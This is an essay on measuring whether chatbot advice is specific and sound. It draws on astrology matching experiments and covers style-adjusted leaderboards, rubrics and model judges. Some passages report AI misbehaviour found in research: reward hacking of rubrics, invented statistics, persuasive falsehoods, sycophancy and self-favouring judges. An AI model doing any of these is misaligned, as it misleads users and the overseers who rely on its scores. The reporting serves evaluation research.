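The writer Baldur Bjarnason made a more sweeping argument in a 2023 essay, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "both damning and correct" in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* Bjarnason compares chatbots to psychics who practice cold reading, in which they make Barnum statements and similar guesses that clients connect to their own lives. Bjarnason thinks RLHF accidentally trains models to do the same. Raters rank whole answers, often without the time or knowledge to check them, so they reward whatever sounds accurate, and the model learns to write statements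 that users will validate for themselves.

The essay also claims that models don't reason and that their apparent intelligence exists only in the user's mind. Later results in mathematics contradict this. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs for Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the result didn't depend on a person reading meaning into the output.

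A model that can prove theorems could still give generic advice, so the claim about RLHF needs its own test. A researcher could give a model the same requests before and after preference training and measure whether its answers become less specific to the people who asked. None of the RLHF experiments described here did this.

One result from training a companion chatbot does fit Bjarnason's mechanism. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to recognize humanlike replies. When they trained it on replies without the preceding conversation, it learned stylistic cues and rewarded replies that sounded human but didn't make sense in context. They then added whole conversations to the training data, and conversations in which they had replaced the user's last message with someone else's, so that the reward model had to learn whether a reply fit the conversation.

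A cold reader avoids claims that a client could check, but models in the experiments on misleading and persuasive answers made such claims. Wen and colleagues' trained model invented statistics, and Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, over 25 per conversation in one case. Those tasks called for evidence, whereas a question about someone's character might reward vagueness. But raters who have no time to check an answer can approve of specific false claims as well as vague true ones.

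## Testing whether an answer fits its own case better than someone else's

To find out whether preference training makes advice more generic, an evaluator needs a measure of specificity. Approval can't serve as that measure, because people also approve of generic statements. Critics of palm reading and astrology had the same problem and dealt with it in two ways. They either gave people the opposite of the reading that their palm or chart called for, or asked them to pick out their own reading from a set that included other people's.

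### Reversed readings

The psychologist Ray Hyman read palms for money as a teenager. Hyman (2003) recalls in *How Not to Test Mediums* that he began as a skeptic who thought clients fitted vague statements to their own lives. But clients praised the accuracy of the readings he took from palmistry books, even when he made very specific claims about their health, and some phoned later to say that a prediction had come true. Within months he believed in palmistry, and he went on to convince his English teacher and the head of a psychology department.

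When Hyman was in his second year at college, a friend who worked as a mentalist persuaded him to tell a client the opposite of what her palm supposedly indicated. She insisted it was the most accurate reading she had ever had. Hyman tried this on other clients with the same result, and changed his major from journalism to psychology to find out why.

If clients accept a reading and its opposite equally readily, their acceptance is no evidence for the rules behind the reading. But Hyman's trials were informal. He knew which readings he had reversed and sat across from the client, so his manner may have made the readings more convincing. Dean and Kelly report in *Artifacts in reasoning* that Geoffrey Dean, a critic of astrology, also found that clients accepted reversed birth chart readings as readily as authentic ones. Astrologers can also fail to notice that a chart is wrong. Dean once showed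 a large group of them a chart that, according to Carlson (1988) in *Astrology*, was the murderer Charles Manson's, and they found the personality of the singer Petula Clark in it because they thought it was hers.

An evaluator could easily try a reversal on a chatbot by having it write one reply advising the pharmacist to take the startup job and another, using the same facts, advising her to stay. Each version would go to half of a group of people in her position. Equal ratings would mean that the ratings don't depend on the recommendation. They wouldn't prove the advice bad, because both choices may be defensible. They also wouldn't show whether the advice fits her better than it fits anyone else with a job offer. To test that, she has to see answers meant for other people.

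### Carlson's test of astrologers

A small test in Quebec in 1992 shows why it helps to have people rate other people's astrological readings as well as their own. An astrologer with 25 years' experience claimed that people would rate her readings at least 75% accurate. She wrote readings for seven people, and each of them rated all seven. Dean and Mather report in *Competitions in astrology* that people gave their own readings an average of 33%, compared with 29% for all the readings together. Each person's highest-rated reading averaged 45%. Only one person rated any reading above 75%, and that person was rating someone else's reading and gave their own 28%. The gap between 33% and 29% is small, and seven people are too few to tell whether it is real.

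Shawn Carlson, a physicist at Berkeley, ran a larger test that *Nature* published in 1985. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983) gives the full account. Astrologers wrote personality descriptions from natal charts, which map the positions of the sun, moon and planets at a person's birth. Each volunteer then read three descriptions, their own and two chosen at random from those of other volunteers, and picked the one that fitted best. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Three respected astrologers helped to design the test and predicted that volunteers would be right at least half the time. Carlson decided in advance to draw a conclusion only from a difference of at least 2.5 standard deviations.

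Carlson designed much of the test to remove clues that had nothing to do with astrology. The astrologers wrote under fixed headings, such as relationships and career, and within a length limit. They couldn't mention a volunteer's age or refer to the chart, because someone who knew that he had "Aries ascending" would recognize the phrase. Carlson also banned advice, since a volunteer might reject an accurate description because he disliked the advice in it. He excluded people who had already had a chart drawn up. Code numbers replaced names, and neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew which number belonged to which volunteer.

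Even so, a volunteer might choose correctly for the wrong reason. If his own description is the most flattering of the three and he picks it because he likes compliments, his choice still counts as a success for astrology. Carlson therefore paired members of the test group with controls who had the same sun sign but were born at least three years earlier or later. Each control read the same three descriptions as the volunteer, none of which was the control's own. If the volunteer's description is flattering, it should attract them both. So should a description of a typical Leo, if both are Leos who read newspaper horoscopes. This general appeal raises both groups' scores, so the difference between the groups shows whether people recognized something about themselves.

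In the test group, 28 of 83 people (34%) picked their own description. In the control group, 42 of 94 people (45%) picked their test-group partner's description. The controls' score was 2.3 standard deviations above guessing, which Carlson attributed to chance. If those 94 people had been the test group in a study without controls, the result would have looked like promising evidence for astrology.

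### Could anyone have passed?

The volunteers' failure counts against astrology only if they would have recognized an accurate description of themselves. To check this, Carlson used a positive control, which uses material known to be valid to show whether a test can detect a real effect. The volunteers had taken the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of 480 true-or-false items that psychologists generally accept as moderately accurate. Each volunteer received three graphs of results and tried to pick their own.

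In the test group, 25 of 56 people (45%) picked their own graphs. But 21 of 50 controls (42%) also picked the test group's graphs, which didn't describe them, so there was no clear sign that anyone had recognized themselves. Carlson suggested that people may have found the graphs hard to relate to, avoided profiles with traits they didn't want to admit, or not known themselves well enough. At his request, the inventory's author searched for any experiment in which people had recognized accurate descriptions of themselves, and found none. Carlson concluded that this half of his study couldn't count against astrology.

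He later pointed out that it didn't help astrologers either. They are confident because clients recognize themselves in their readings. If people can't pick out an accurate description of themselves from several, that recognition is worthless as evidence, whether or not astrology works. The same would apply if a chatbot's developers cited users who felt understood.

Wyman and Vyse had more success with a positive control. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 college students tried to pick their own results from a pair, one real and one bogus, once with astrological summaries and once with profiles from the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a questionnaire that measures five broad personality traits. The students recognized their real personality profiles more often than chance would predict, but they picked the right astrological summary only 46% of the time, according to Vyse, when guessing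 would give 50%. Their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both, so the ratings alone would have given reason to believe in both methods.

With 52 students, the 46% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 60%, so the test could have missed a weak ability to recognize one's own horoscope. The positive control, a personality profile, also has an advantage over astrology because it summarizes the student's own answers. A student who has just reported being untidy may recognize her own statement rather than gain any insight. The profile is a suitable comparison for testing chatbots, which also work from what people tell them.

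### Ertel's objections

In the other half of Carlson's study, the astrologers did the matching, so the result didn't depend on how well the volunteers knew themselves. For each natal chart, an astrologer received three personality profiles and chose the one that fitted best. They were right in 40 of 116 cases (34%), about what guessing would give and 3.3 standard deviations below the 50% the advisers had predicted. They were no more likely to be right when they rated the match highly.

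The psychologist Suitbert Ertel argues in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009) that the test was unfair because choosing from three profiles is harder than choosing from two, and because random decoys will sometimes resemble the right answer. One astrologer withdrew after noticing that her three profiles were often quite similar. Ertel also thought the sample was too small to detect a weak effect.

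Ertel then reanalyzed the astrologers' rankings of all three profiles. They ranked the correct one first or second in 86 of 116 cases, when guessing would give about 77. Guessing would do at least that well 5.4% of the time. The astrologers had also rated each profile from 1 to 10, and correct profiles tended to get slightly higher ratings (p = 0.037). Ertel thinks these results make Carlson's negative verdict untenable, but not that they verify astrology. *Support for astrology from Carlson experiment* goes further and calls the results "extraordinary".

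Carlson's data give the astrologers only weak support. The advisers had made their prediction about first choices, which were right no more often than guesses. Carlson had also planned to combine first and second choices, which he did by counting how often the correct profile came last. It came last less often than expected, but the difference was two standard deviations, short of the 2.5 he had required. Ertel treats the ratings as a replication of the rankings, but the same astrologers produced both from the same profiles, so one lucky sample could explain both results. In the data Ertel read off Carlson's graphs, only 5 of the 19 profiles that astrologers rated 9 or 10 were correct, so their highest ratings did not help identify the correct profiles.

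Other matching tests don't support a larger effect either. Ertel's two results correspond to effect sizes of 0.15 and 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Overviews*, a chapter of the book *Understanding Astrology*, gives 0.03 for astrology in matching tests generally. An effect size of 0.03 means being right 51.5% of the time when choosing between two options.

Still, Ertel's point about decoys holds for any test of this kind. If the wrong answers are nearly the same as the right one, even an excellent judge will fail. A skeptic could unintentionally produce a failure by choosing decoys badly.

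### The 2024 test

Greenberg and Ferretti (2024) took more care over this in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* For each of 12 people, astrologers chose the person's chart from five. They had about 50 pieces of information on each person, including a short life story, a description of home life in childhood, and how lucky the person felt. Astrologers had suggested the questions used to collect this information. All five charts came from the same year so that a person's age wouldn't give away the answer, but the charts' dates were at least 21 days apart and the charts all had different sun and moon signs.

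The analysis covered 152 people who had some experience of astrology and expected to beat chance. They got 2.49 charts right on average (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.70), while guessing would give 2.4. Nobody got more than five right, although more than half thought they had. The five who described themselves as world-class experts thought they had got about ten right but averaged 2.2. These five also mostly disagreed with one another, with any two choosing the same chart 28% of the time, compared with 20% from guessing.

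One result favored astrology. At someone's request, Greenberg and Ferretti separately analyzed 17 participants they could confirm were professionals. This group averaged 3.29 correct charts, which would be unlikely if they were all guessing independently (p = 0.003). Greenberg and Ferretti consider this only a lead for future research, because they hadn't planned the analysis and the group was small.

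The small number of charts is another reason for doubt. Suppose the professionals learned the same rules from the same books, and the rules happen to fit three of the 12 people. All 17 will then tend to get those three right, and one coincidence will look like 17 successes. Something like this may have happened, since on three of the questions 47% of the professionals gave the correct answer. Carlson found the same flaw in an experiment by the psychologist Vernon Clark around 1960, in which 30 astrologers all judged the same ten pairs of charts and averaged almost six right. To reduce the effect of this kind of luck, an evaluator needs more cases, not more judges. An AI evaluation with thousands of raters but only a dozen prompts is open to the same error.

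The 2024 test also had no positive control. Greenberg and Ferretti argue that the task was fair because the astrologers still felt confident after completing it. The astrologers' confidence makes it hard for them to complain that they had too little information, but it doesn't show that anyone could have succeeded.

### A swap test for AI advice

Asking users to find their own answer among answers to people with similar problems is only a proposal for AI advice, because the evidence for this design comes from personality readings. A few AI experiments have swapped material for other purposes. For example, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* used mismatched questions, and *Echo-N1* replaced messages. Neither asked users to find their own answer.

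An evaluator could start with 60 people, each deciding whether to accept a job offer. The chatbot answers all of them under the same settings. The evaluator sorts the people into 20 groups of three, and each person sees the three answers written for their group in random order and picks the one they think was written for them. Nobody who knows which answer belongs to whom should be in the room, because their body language could give it away. In one of Dean's experiments, astrologers could pick out people with extreme personalities when they could read Dean's body language, but did no better than chance when they couldn't.

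The groups serve the same purpose as Carlson's controls. If all three members of a group choose the same answer because it is flattering, longer or more confident in tone, exactly one of them is right, which is what guessing would give on average. A shared taste for flattery, length or confidence therefore can't raise the overall score.

If everyone in a group chooses the most flattering answer, the test can miss a real effect, because it can't detect that the other two answers also suited the people they were written for. The evaluator should therefore group answers of similar length and tone, or edit them to match.

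What the test measures depends on how similar the people in a group are. If the pharmacist's decoys are about a divorce and a broken boiler, she will recognize her own answer even if it's useless. If they are for two other hospital pharmacists with startup offers, she has to notice whether the answer responds to her particular circumstances, but the three may be so alike that they need the same advice. Evaluators could run the test at both levels of difficulty, and should always report how they chose the decoys.

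The hardest part is handling details that give away whose answer it is. Chatbots often repeat the question, and an answer that begins "As a 41-year-old pharmacist with two children" reveals whom it was written for before it offers any advice. A single clue can also bias how someone reads the rest. Hyman describes a test of a medium in which each client read two transcripts, their own and another person's. One man, whose male partner had died, was impressed that one transcript opened with the presence of a male, while the other opened with "a woman's energy". He correctly chose the first, and marked nine striking hits in it and none in the other. Hyman suspects that deciding which transcript was his influenced how the man read the rest of it.

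Deleting every personal detail would remove some that make the advice useful. The remark about the startup's months of funding, for example, is useful because the pharmacist hadn't mentioned them. The evaluator could have the chatbot give its recommendation and reasons without restating the facts, much as Carlson's astrologers had to leave out the chart. Alternatively, the evaluator could put the pharmacist's job, age and family into all three answers, so that only the reasoning differs. Each member of her group would then need a separately edited set, which makes the balance between them less exact. The evaluator could also test both the original and the edited answers. If people recognize their answers only in the original version, the chatbot has probably been repeating their details rather than using them.

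The test also needs a positive control. A career adviser could answer the same 60 people, and the evaluator could test those answers in the same way. If people can't tell which of the adviser's answers was written for them either, the chatbot's failure is only weak evidence about the chatbot. A negative control would also be useful. The chatbot would write answers knowing only that someone has a job offer, and the evaluator would assign them to people at random. A success rate clearly above one third would then point to a leak in the procedure.

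Strangers could repeat the exercise by reading a person's request and choosing the answer written for it. They see everything the chatbot saw, and its compliments aren't aimed at them. But they can't tell whether the chatbot understood something the person only hinted at, so it is worth asking both the strangers and the person who made the request. Both groups would be reading about other people's private lives, which requires those people's consent and some care in removing names.

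### How many correct choices are enough

With n people and three options, guessing gives n/3 correct choices on average, with a standard deviation of

√(n × 1/3 × 2/3)

For 60 people, that is 20 correct choices with a standard deviation of 3.65. If 30 people choose correctly, the result is

(30 − 20) / 3.65 ≈ 2.7

standard deviations above chance. Guessing would do at least this well about 0.6% of the time.

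That is good evidence of some specificity, but 50% correct doesn't mean that half the people recognized their answers. If a share k recognize theirs and everyone else guesses, the proportion correct is

k + (1 − k)/3

and 50% correct corresponds to a k of 25%. Allowing for sampling error, the share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

Detecting a weaker effect takes many more people. Carlson originally aimed for 128 volunteers because a success rate of 50% would then be four standard deviations above chance. If only one person in ten recognizes their answer and the rest guess, the success rate is 40%, and it takes about 313 people for the expected result to reach 2.5 standard deviations. Very small tests are nearly useless. In the test of the medium, four of the six clients picked the right transcript, but guessing does at least that well 34% of the time. The researchers still announced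 a success, based on the man with the nine hits, whom they had singled out after seeing the results.

Ratings can also measure specificity. Each person rates all three answers without knowing which is theirs. The evaluator then takes the average rating that answers get from their owners and subtracts the average they get from other people. The vague statement that earlier beat a more specific one on approval, by 95% to 60%, loses on this measure by 2 points to 50, because other people accept it almost as often as its owners do.

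### Specific answers can be wrong

An answer can fit one person perfectly and still be false or harmful, like the reply that excused a user's two-year lie to a girlfriend. Sycophancy may help an answer pass this test, because a user can easily recognize a reply that repeats her own opinions. If a chatbot wrongly assures the pharmacist that her hospital can't enforce her contract, she will still recognize the reply as meant for her. Finding such errors takes other methods, such as planting known flaws or waiting for outcomes.

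Good advice can also fail the test. Three people who are about to join startups without asking about funding should all be told to ask. If the chatbot tells them this in nearly the same words, they can only guess which answer is theirs, and the score will be about a third.

A low score counts more against an answer that is supposed to be about one particular thing. If writers can't tell comments on their own essay from comments on someone else's, the comments are of little use, however insightful they sound. The same is true of a reading of someone's character or a review of a research proposal. Even in these cases, the score is safer as a check than as a training target, because the easiest way for a model to make its answers recognizable is to repeat what people told it.

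## Separating style from content: blinding, statistical adjustment and item-by-item rating

Decoy tests don't measure quality, so evaluators usually go back to asking people to judge it. They can limit the influence of misleading cues by hiding them from raters, estimating their effect and subtracting it, or asking about one aspect at a time.

### Hiding the source

Arena hides both models' names until the visitor votes, and its official rankings exclude votes cast after the names are revealed. Visitors can still ask a model who it is, so Arena filters out conversations with questions like "What is your name?". Those conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

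Hiding a model's name removes the effect of reputation, but other clues to the source remain. In 2026 Arena began turning one in ten ordinary chats into a blind comparison between two randomly chosen models. A model did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Voters may have recognized a familiar style, or models may be better at continuing text from their own company's models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a similar pattern for Google's Gemini models, which did better when the preceding answers also came from Gemini.

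Waiting time can also influence voters. The data company Scale AI runs a chat platform where users compare two anonymous answers as they load. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers that took longer to load won more often, with length and formatting held equal. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though the slower answers may also have been better in ways it didn't measure. An evaluator can remove this clue by showing neither answer until both are complete.

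### Rewriting answers in one style

Stricter blinding removes the style as well as the name. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers used a language model to put ideas from people and from AI into the same style and format, so that the writing wouldn't influence the experts comparing them. In a small check, experts who tried to tell which ideas came from AI were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

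That check shows only that rewriting hid the source, and the paper concedes that rewriting could change the substance of the ideas. A rewriter can add a missing step to a muddled proposal or drop a qualification from a careful one. If it turns "you should probably stay" into "you should stay", the pharmacist gets different advice. It may also move the sentence about months of funding to the middle of a paragraph, where she is less likely to notice it. For a joke or a message of condolence, style is much of what the evaluator wants to measure.

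Rewriting doesn't always remove the influence of the source, either. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), language models favored their own answers when judging. Rewriting all the answers in a humorous or attractive style reduced this favoritism but didn't eliminate it, perhaps because the models also favored their own choice of content.

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single rewrite can write each answer in both styles. If answer A is brisk and answer B is warm, raters also see a warm A and a brisk B. Comparing A with B in the same style estimates the effect of content, and comparing the two versions of each answer estimates the effect of style. Someone still has to check that the rewriting didn't change the claims or how confidently each one is stated.

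### Asking someone with no stake

The evaluator can also have someone other than the user rate the answers, which removes most of the reward for agreeing with the user. These raters may still tend to prefer long or confident answers, and the crowdworkers who judged replies to other people's misconceptions sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood.

A stranger also doesn't know what the person who wrote a request wanted. Arena used to let other members of an online community vote on AI-made videos, but since March 2026 it has counted only votes from the person who wrote the request. That makes sense for videos, but it would be a poor rule for quarrels, where the writer is a party to the dispute. For personal advice, an evaluator could ask the user whether the reply showed an understanding of her situation and ask strangers whether its recommendation was sound.

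### Adding style to the leaderboard formula

Blinding has to happen before people vote. Statistical adjustment works on votes that already exist. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula, which otherwise contains only each model's strength. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, published the method in August 2024. With a single style feature, the formula becomes

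P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + g × d)))

where a and b are the models' scores, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is the weight voters give to that difference. A computer finds the scores and g together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the scores.

For length, d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Comparing an answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one of 500 gives about 0.02, while comparing 40 tokens with 20 gives 0.33. Dividing by the sum makes the 20 extra tokens count for more in short answers, where they are more noticeable. Li and colleagues then put the features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

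The regression can separate length from strength because a model's answers vary in length. Suppose A's answer is one unit longer than B's in 90% of votes and one unit shorter in the rest. A wins 69% of votes when its answer is longer and 45% when it is shorter. These rates fit a − b = 0.3 and g = 0.5. A won 67% of all votes, which would give it a lead of 120 Elo points without the adjustment for length. For answers of equal length, the formula predicts that A would win 57% of votes, a lead of 52 points.

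Li and colleagues adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After this adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the rankings.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had already made a similar adjustment to AlpacaEval, a test that uses a language model as the judge. Each model answers 805 requests, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer.

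Dubois and colleagues predict each comparison from the two models' strengths, the difference in length, and how hard the request is for the baseline. The effect of length flattens out, so the tenth extra paragraph matters less than the first. They then set the length difference to zero, leave the other terms unchanged, and average the predictions over all 805 requests. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

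To see how easily a developer could game the test, the researchers told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with concise answers and 64.3% with detailed ones. After the adjustment, its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Adjusting for length lets a developer game the score by cutting answers short whenever the model is doing badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large length effects, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

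The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). But Arena hadn't yet begun adjusting for style, so its ranking still reflected voters' own preference for longer answers.

### How far rankings move

On Scale AI's platform, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Effects this large mean that adjustment can change which model ranks first. The French site Compar:IA adjusts for length and formatting by default, and in July 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues recorded its model rankings with and without the adjustment.

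| Leaderboard | Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compar:IA, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Medium | 2 | 28 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Scale AI, 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |

How far a model moves in the ranking depends on which features the analyst adjusts for. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis of earlier Compar:IA votes, GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when they adjusted for formatting alone, and 43 when they also adjusted for length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

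According to its data description, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style adjustment. Since August 2025 it has shown the unadjusted ranking by default for search, because style affected votes differently in search. In May 2026 it added terms to adjust for the two biases it had found in comparisons that start from ordinary chats, one towards the answer on the left and one towards the company whose model wrote the earlier turns.

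### What adjustment misses and what it removes by mistake

A regression can adjust only for features that have been measured. Arena's first adjustment left out tone, so votes that a model won by sounding cheerful still counted toward its measured strength. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to classify the tone of each answer, then added tone and emoji to the regression. Very positive answers had won 64% of votes against neutral ones. After the new adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

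The same problem arises with every kind of persuasion that nobody has labeled, such as invented statistics or agreement with the user's opinion. Even labeling may not be enough. The formula estimates a feature's weight from answers that vary, so if each model flattered its users to a fixed degree, the formula could not separate the effect of flattery from the model's strength. In the earlier example, A's answers were sometimes shorter than B's. If they had always been one unit longer, a lead of 0.8 could have come from length, strength or any mixture of the two.

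Adjustment can also remove real quality. Li and colleagues warn that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Suppose that an extra unit of length adds 0.5 to an answer's appeal, 0.3 because voters like long answers and 0.2 because long answers contain more useful points. The regression estimates only the total, so it subtracts 0.5 from the score of a model that writes one unit more than its rivals, although 0.2 of that, or about 35 Elo points, came from the more useful content.

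Varied vocabulary raises the same difficulty. On Compar:IA, an answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied than its rival's had 16.8% higher odds of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this measure may partly reflect specific, technical words. Subtracting the effect of variety could therefore penalize the kind of answer that would pass a decoy test.

Comparisons with tests of model ability provide no evidence that heavier adjustment improves a ranking. The Compar:IA ranking's correlation with the broadest test fell slightly after adjustment for formatting, and to 0.64 after adjustment for the full set of features. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. Readers then need to decide how much of the effect of style is bias only when the two rankings put a pair of models in different orders. Votes alone can't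 show which order is right, so settling it requires an experiment that varies the style and keeps the content fixed.

### Splitting the judgment into items

Forer's students gave full marks to a sketch while rejecting some of its statements, which suggests asking about each part separately. A rubric does this with a list of criteria for one task. An answer's score is usually

(total weight of the criteria it meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

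A rubric for the pharmacist's question might give 8 points for asking about the startup's funding, 5 for suggesting that a lawyer read her contract, and 2 for mentioning the value of the shares. A reply that meets the first and last criteria scores 10 out of 15, or 67%, regardless of its style.

*Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks, shows how much work a careful rubric takes. A language model drafts criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then write the detailed criteria, usually 15 to 40 per task, and weight each from 1 to 10. At least one other expert in the field reviews the criteria, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, argues that self-contained criteria make grading objective and neutral about style.

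Some results support item-by-item rating. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes an automated evaluator of health advice that asks yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall score. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its agreement with six clinical experts was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an evaluator that scored answers as a whole. The new evaluator therefore reproduces the clinicians' opinions much better, but this result doesn't show that patients who follow the preferred advice do better.

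But a list of criteria doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors independently graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria. Their agreement was 0.198 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least on content, such as the proposal's motivation and methodology. Agreement was 0.787 on a cruder measure that gives partial credit for near misses and doesn't correct for chance. Without that correction, agreement can be high even when grades are random. Two graders who each pass 90% of drafts at random will agree on 82% of them.

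A rubric can show where raters disagree even if it doesn't make them agree. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) asked annotators separately which text they preferred for its content, for its style, and as a draft to edit. Agreement was 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and 0.400 on editing. But annotators often chose "both", so some of this agreement was that the texts were equally good.

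### When models learn the rubric

Rubrics are also used as training rewards, which can teach a model to meet the criteria without improving its answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using another language model to check its answers against a rubric. Three stronger models then compared its medical answers with those it gave before training. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

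Training raised the answers' ratings for completeness by about one point on a seven-point scale, but lowered them by 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' content explains this, since 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on its claims being true or on its leaving something out. Even an expert who can list what good advice should mention can't list every way it might mislead. A reply could earn all 15 points for mentioning the pharmacist's funding, contract and shares even if it was wrong about all three.

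Checker mistakes are a separate problem. With a weak checker, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, but it stayed between 15% and 21% with a better checker. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Rubric writers can partly prevent this by putting one claim in each item.

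*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical consultations. Training raised rubric coverage by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28. Judges from two model families, shown the answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model. All of these judges are language models, and people might have voted differently. Voters often reward length, so some might have preferred the longer, less accurate answers.

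The proposed remedies make it harder for a model to trade one quality for another or to memorize the list of criteria. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities decline as the total score rises, so they compare answers on each quality separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random criteria during training. It also regrades the answers with a stronger judge to measure how much the training judge overrates them. Neither method adds criteria that the rubric's writers missed, although Xia and colleagues also try to infer missing criteria from overall preferences.

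### Experts and laypeople

A rubric depends on who writes and applies it, and experts are the usual choice. Experts clearly help when they can check something others can't, as an employment lawyer can with the pharmacist's contract. By contrast, an answer's tone misled the crowdworkers who looked for factual errors.

However, Arena visitors' votes agreed well with experts' votes, so expertise doesn't always change which reply is preferred. The pharmacist is also still a better judge than the lawyer of whether a reply was clear.

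Experts don't reliably agree about open-ended work. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four school counseling experts rated how helpful 24 counseling sessions were. Any two gave the same rating 47% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation was only 0.27 among the instructors who graded research proposals, no better than the 0.30 among the human raters of pictures, job letters and funny phrases in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. The tasks are too different to rank the groups by agreement.

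Averaging makes expert scores more stable. If a single rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of four is

4r / (1 + 3r)

A single counseling expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.53, so the average of four experts' ratings reaches 0.82. But reliability measures only how consistently the experts rank the sessions. If all four like a gentle voice, that raises reliability just as a shared ability to recognize good counseling would.

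How much a consensus proves therefore depends on how the experts reached it. Suppose three experts choose between two answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three choose the same answer, it is the right one with a probability of

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If they learned the same habits from the same teacher and always agree, the probability stays at 70%.

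Expert agreement is better evidence when the experts trained separately, judged alone, and work in a field that corrects their mistakes. An employment lawyer finds out when a court rejects her reading of a contract, but literary critics seldom get such a correction, so their agreement may show only that they have similar tastes.

The rating form can create agreement too. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) tested this with language models as evaluators. When each model wrote its own rubric, they hardly agreed, and giving them a common structure increased agreement the most. Giving them relevant knowledge increased agreement further in education and academic work but reduced it in literature. Human experts may behave differently, which researchers can check by having some experts write their own criteria before seeing the official list.

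## Model judges and debate as substitutes for human preference

Experts are expensive, and even a crowd of laypeople needs days to rate what a chatbot can write in minutes, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that replaces a human rater. AlpacaEval uses one, and model judges graded the medical answers in the experiments on rubric training.

The simplest model judge is an ordinary chatbot with written instructions. It receives a request, two answers and perhaps a rubric, and replies "A", "B" or "tie". The evaluator can also check the probability the model gave to each reply, which shows how close the decision was. A reward model is also a judge, but it learns from human choices instead of following instructions.

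### Checking a judge against people

Evaluators usually check a model judge by running it on pairs that people have already rated and counting how often it makes the same choice. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 this way, using 15,000 pairs of short arguments whose quality crowdworkers had rated. Among the pairs it could decide, the smaller judge agreed with the crowd 55% of the time when the crowd's preference was slight and 93% of the time when it was strong. The larger judge did slightly better, and on another set of arguments it agreed with each of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

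These good results suggest that the judge could replace human voters, but they don't show that the voters were right. When only one reply to a mathematical question was correct, Arena voters picked it 74% of the time. A judge that always picked the correct reply would therefore agree with those voters 74% of the time, while one that copied all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time. An evaluator who selects judges by their agreement with people would choose the second judge.

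Evaluators can test whether a judge resists what fools people only in cases where they know people are wrong. This usually means hiding a known answer from the judge. In those cases, low agreement with people is a good sign.

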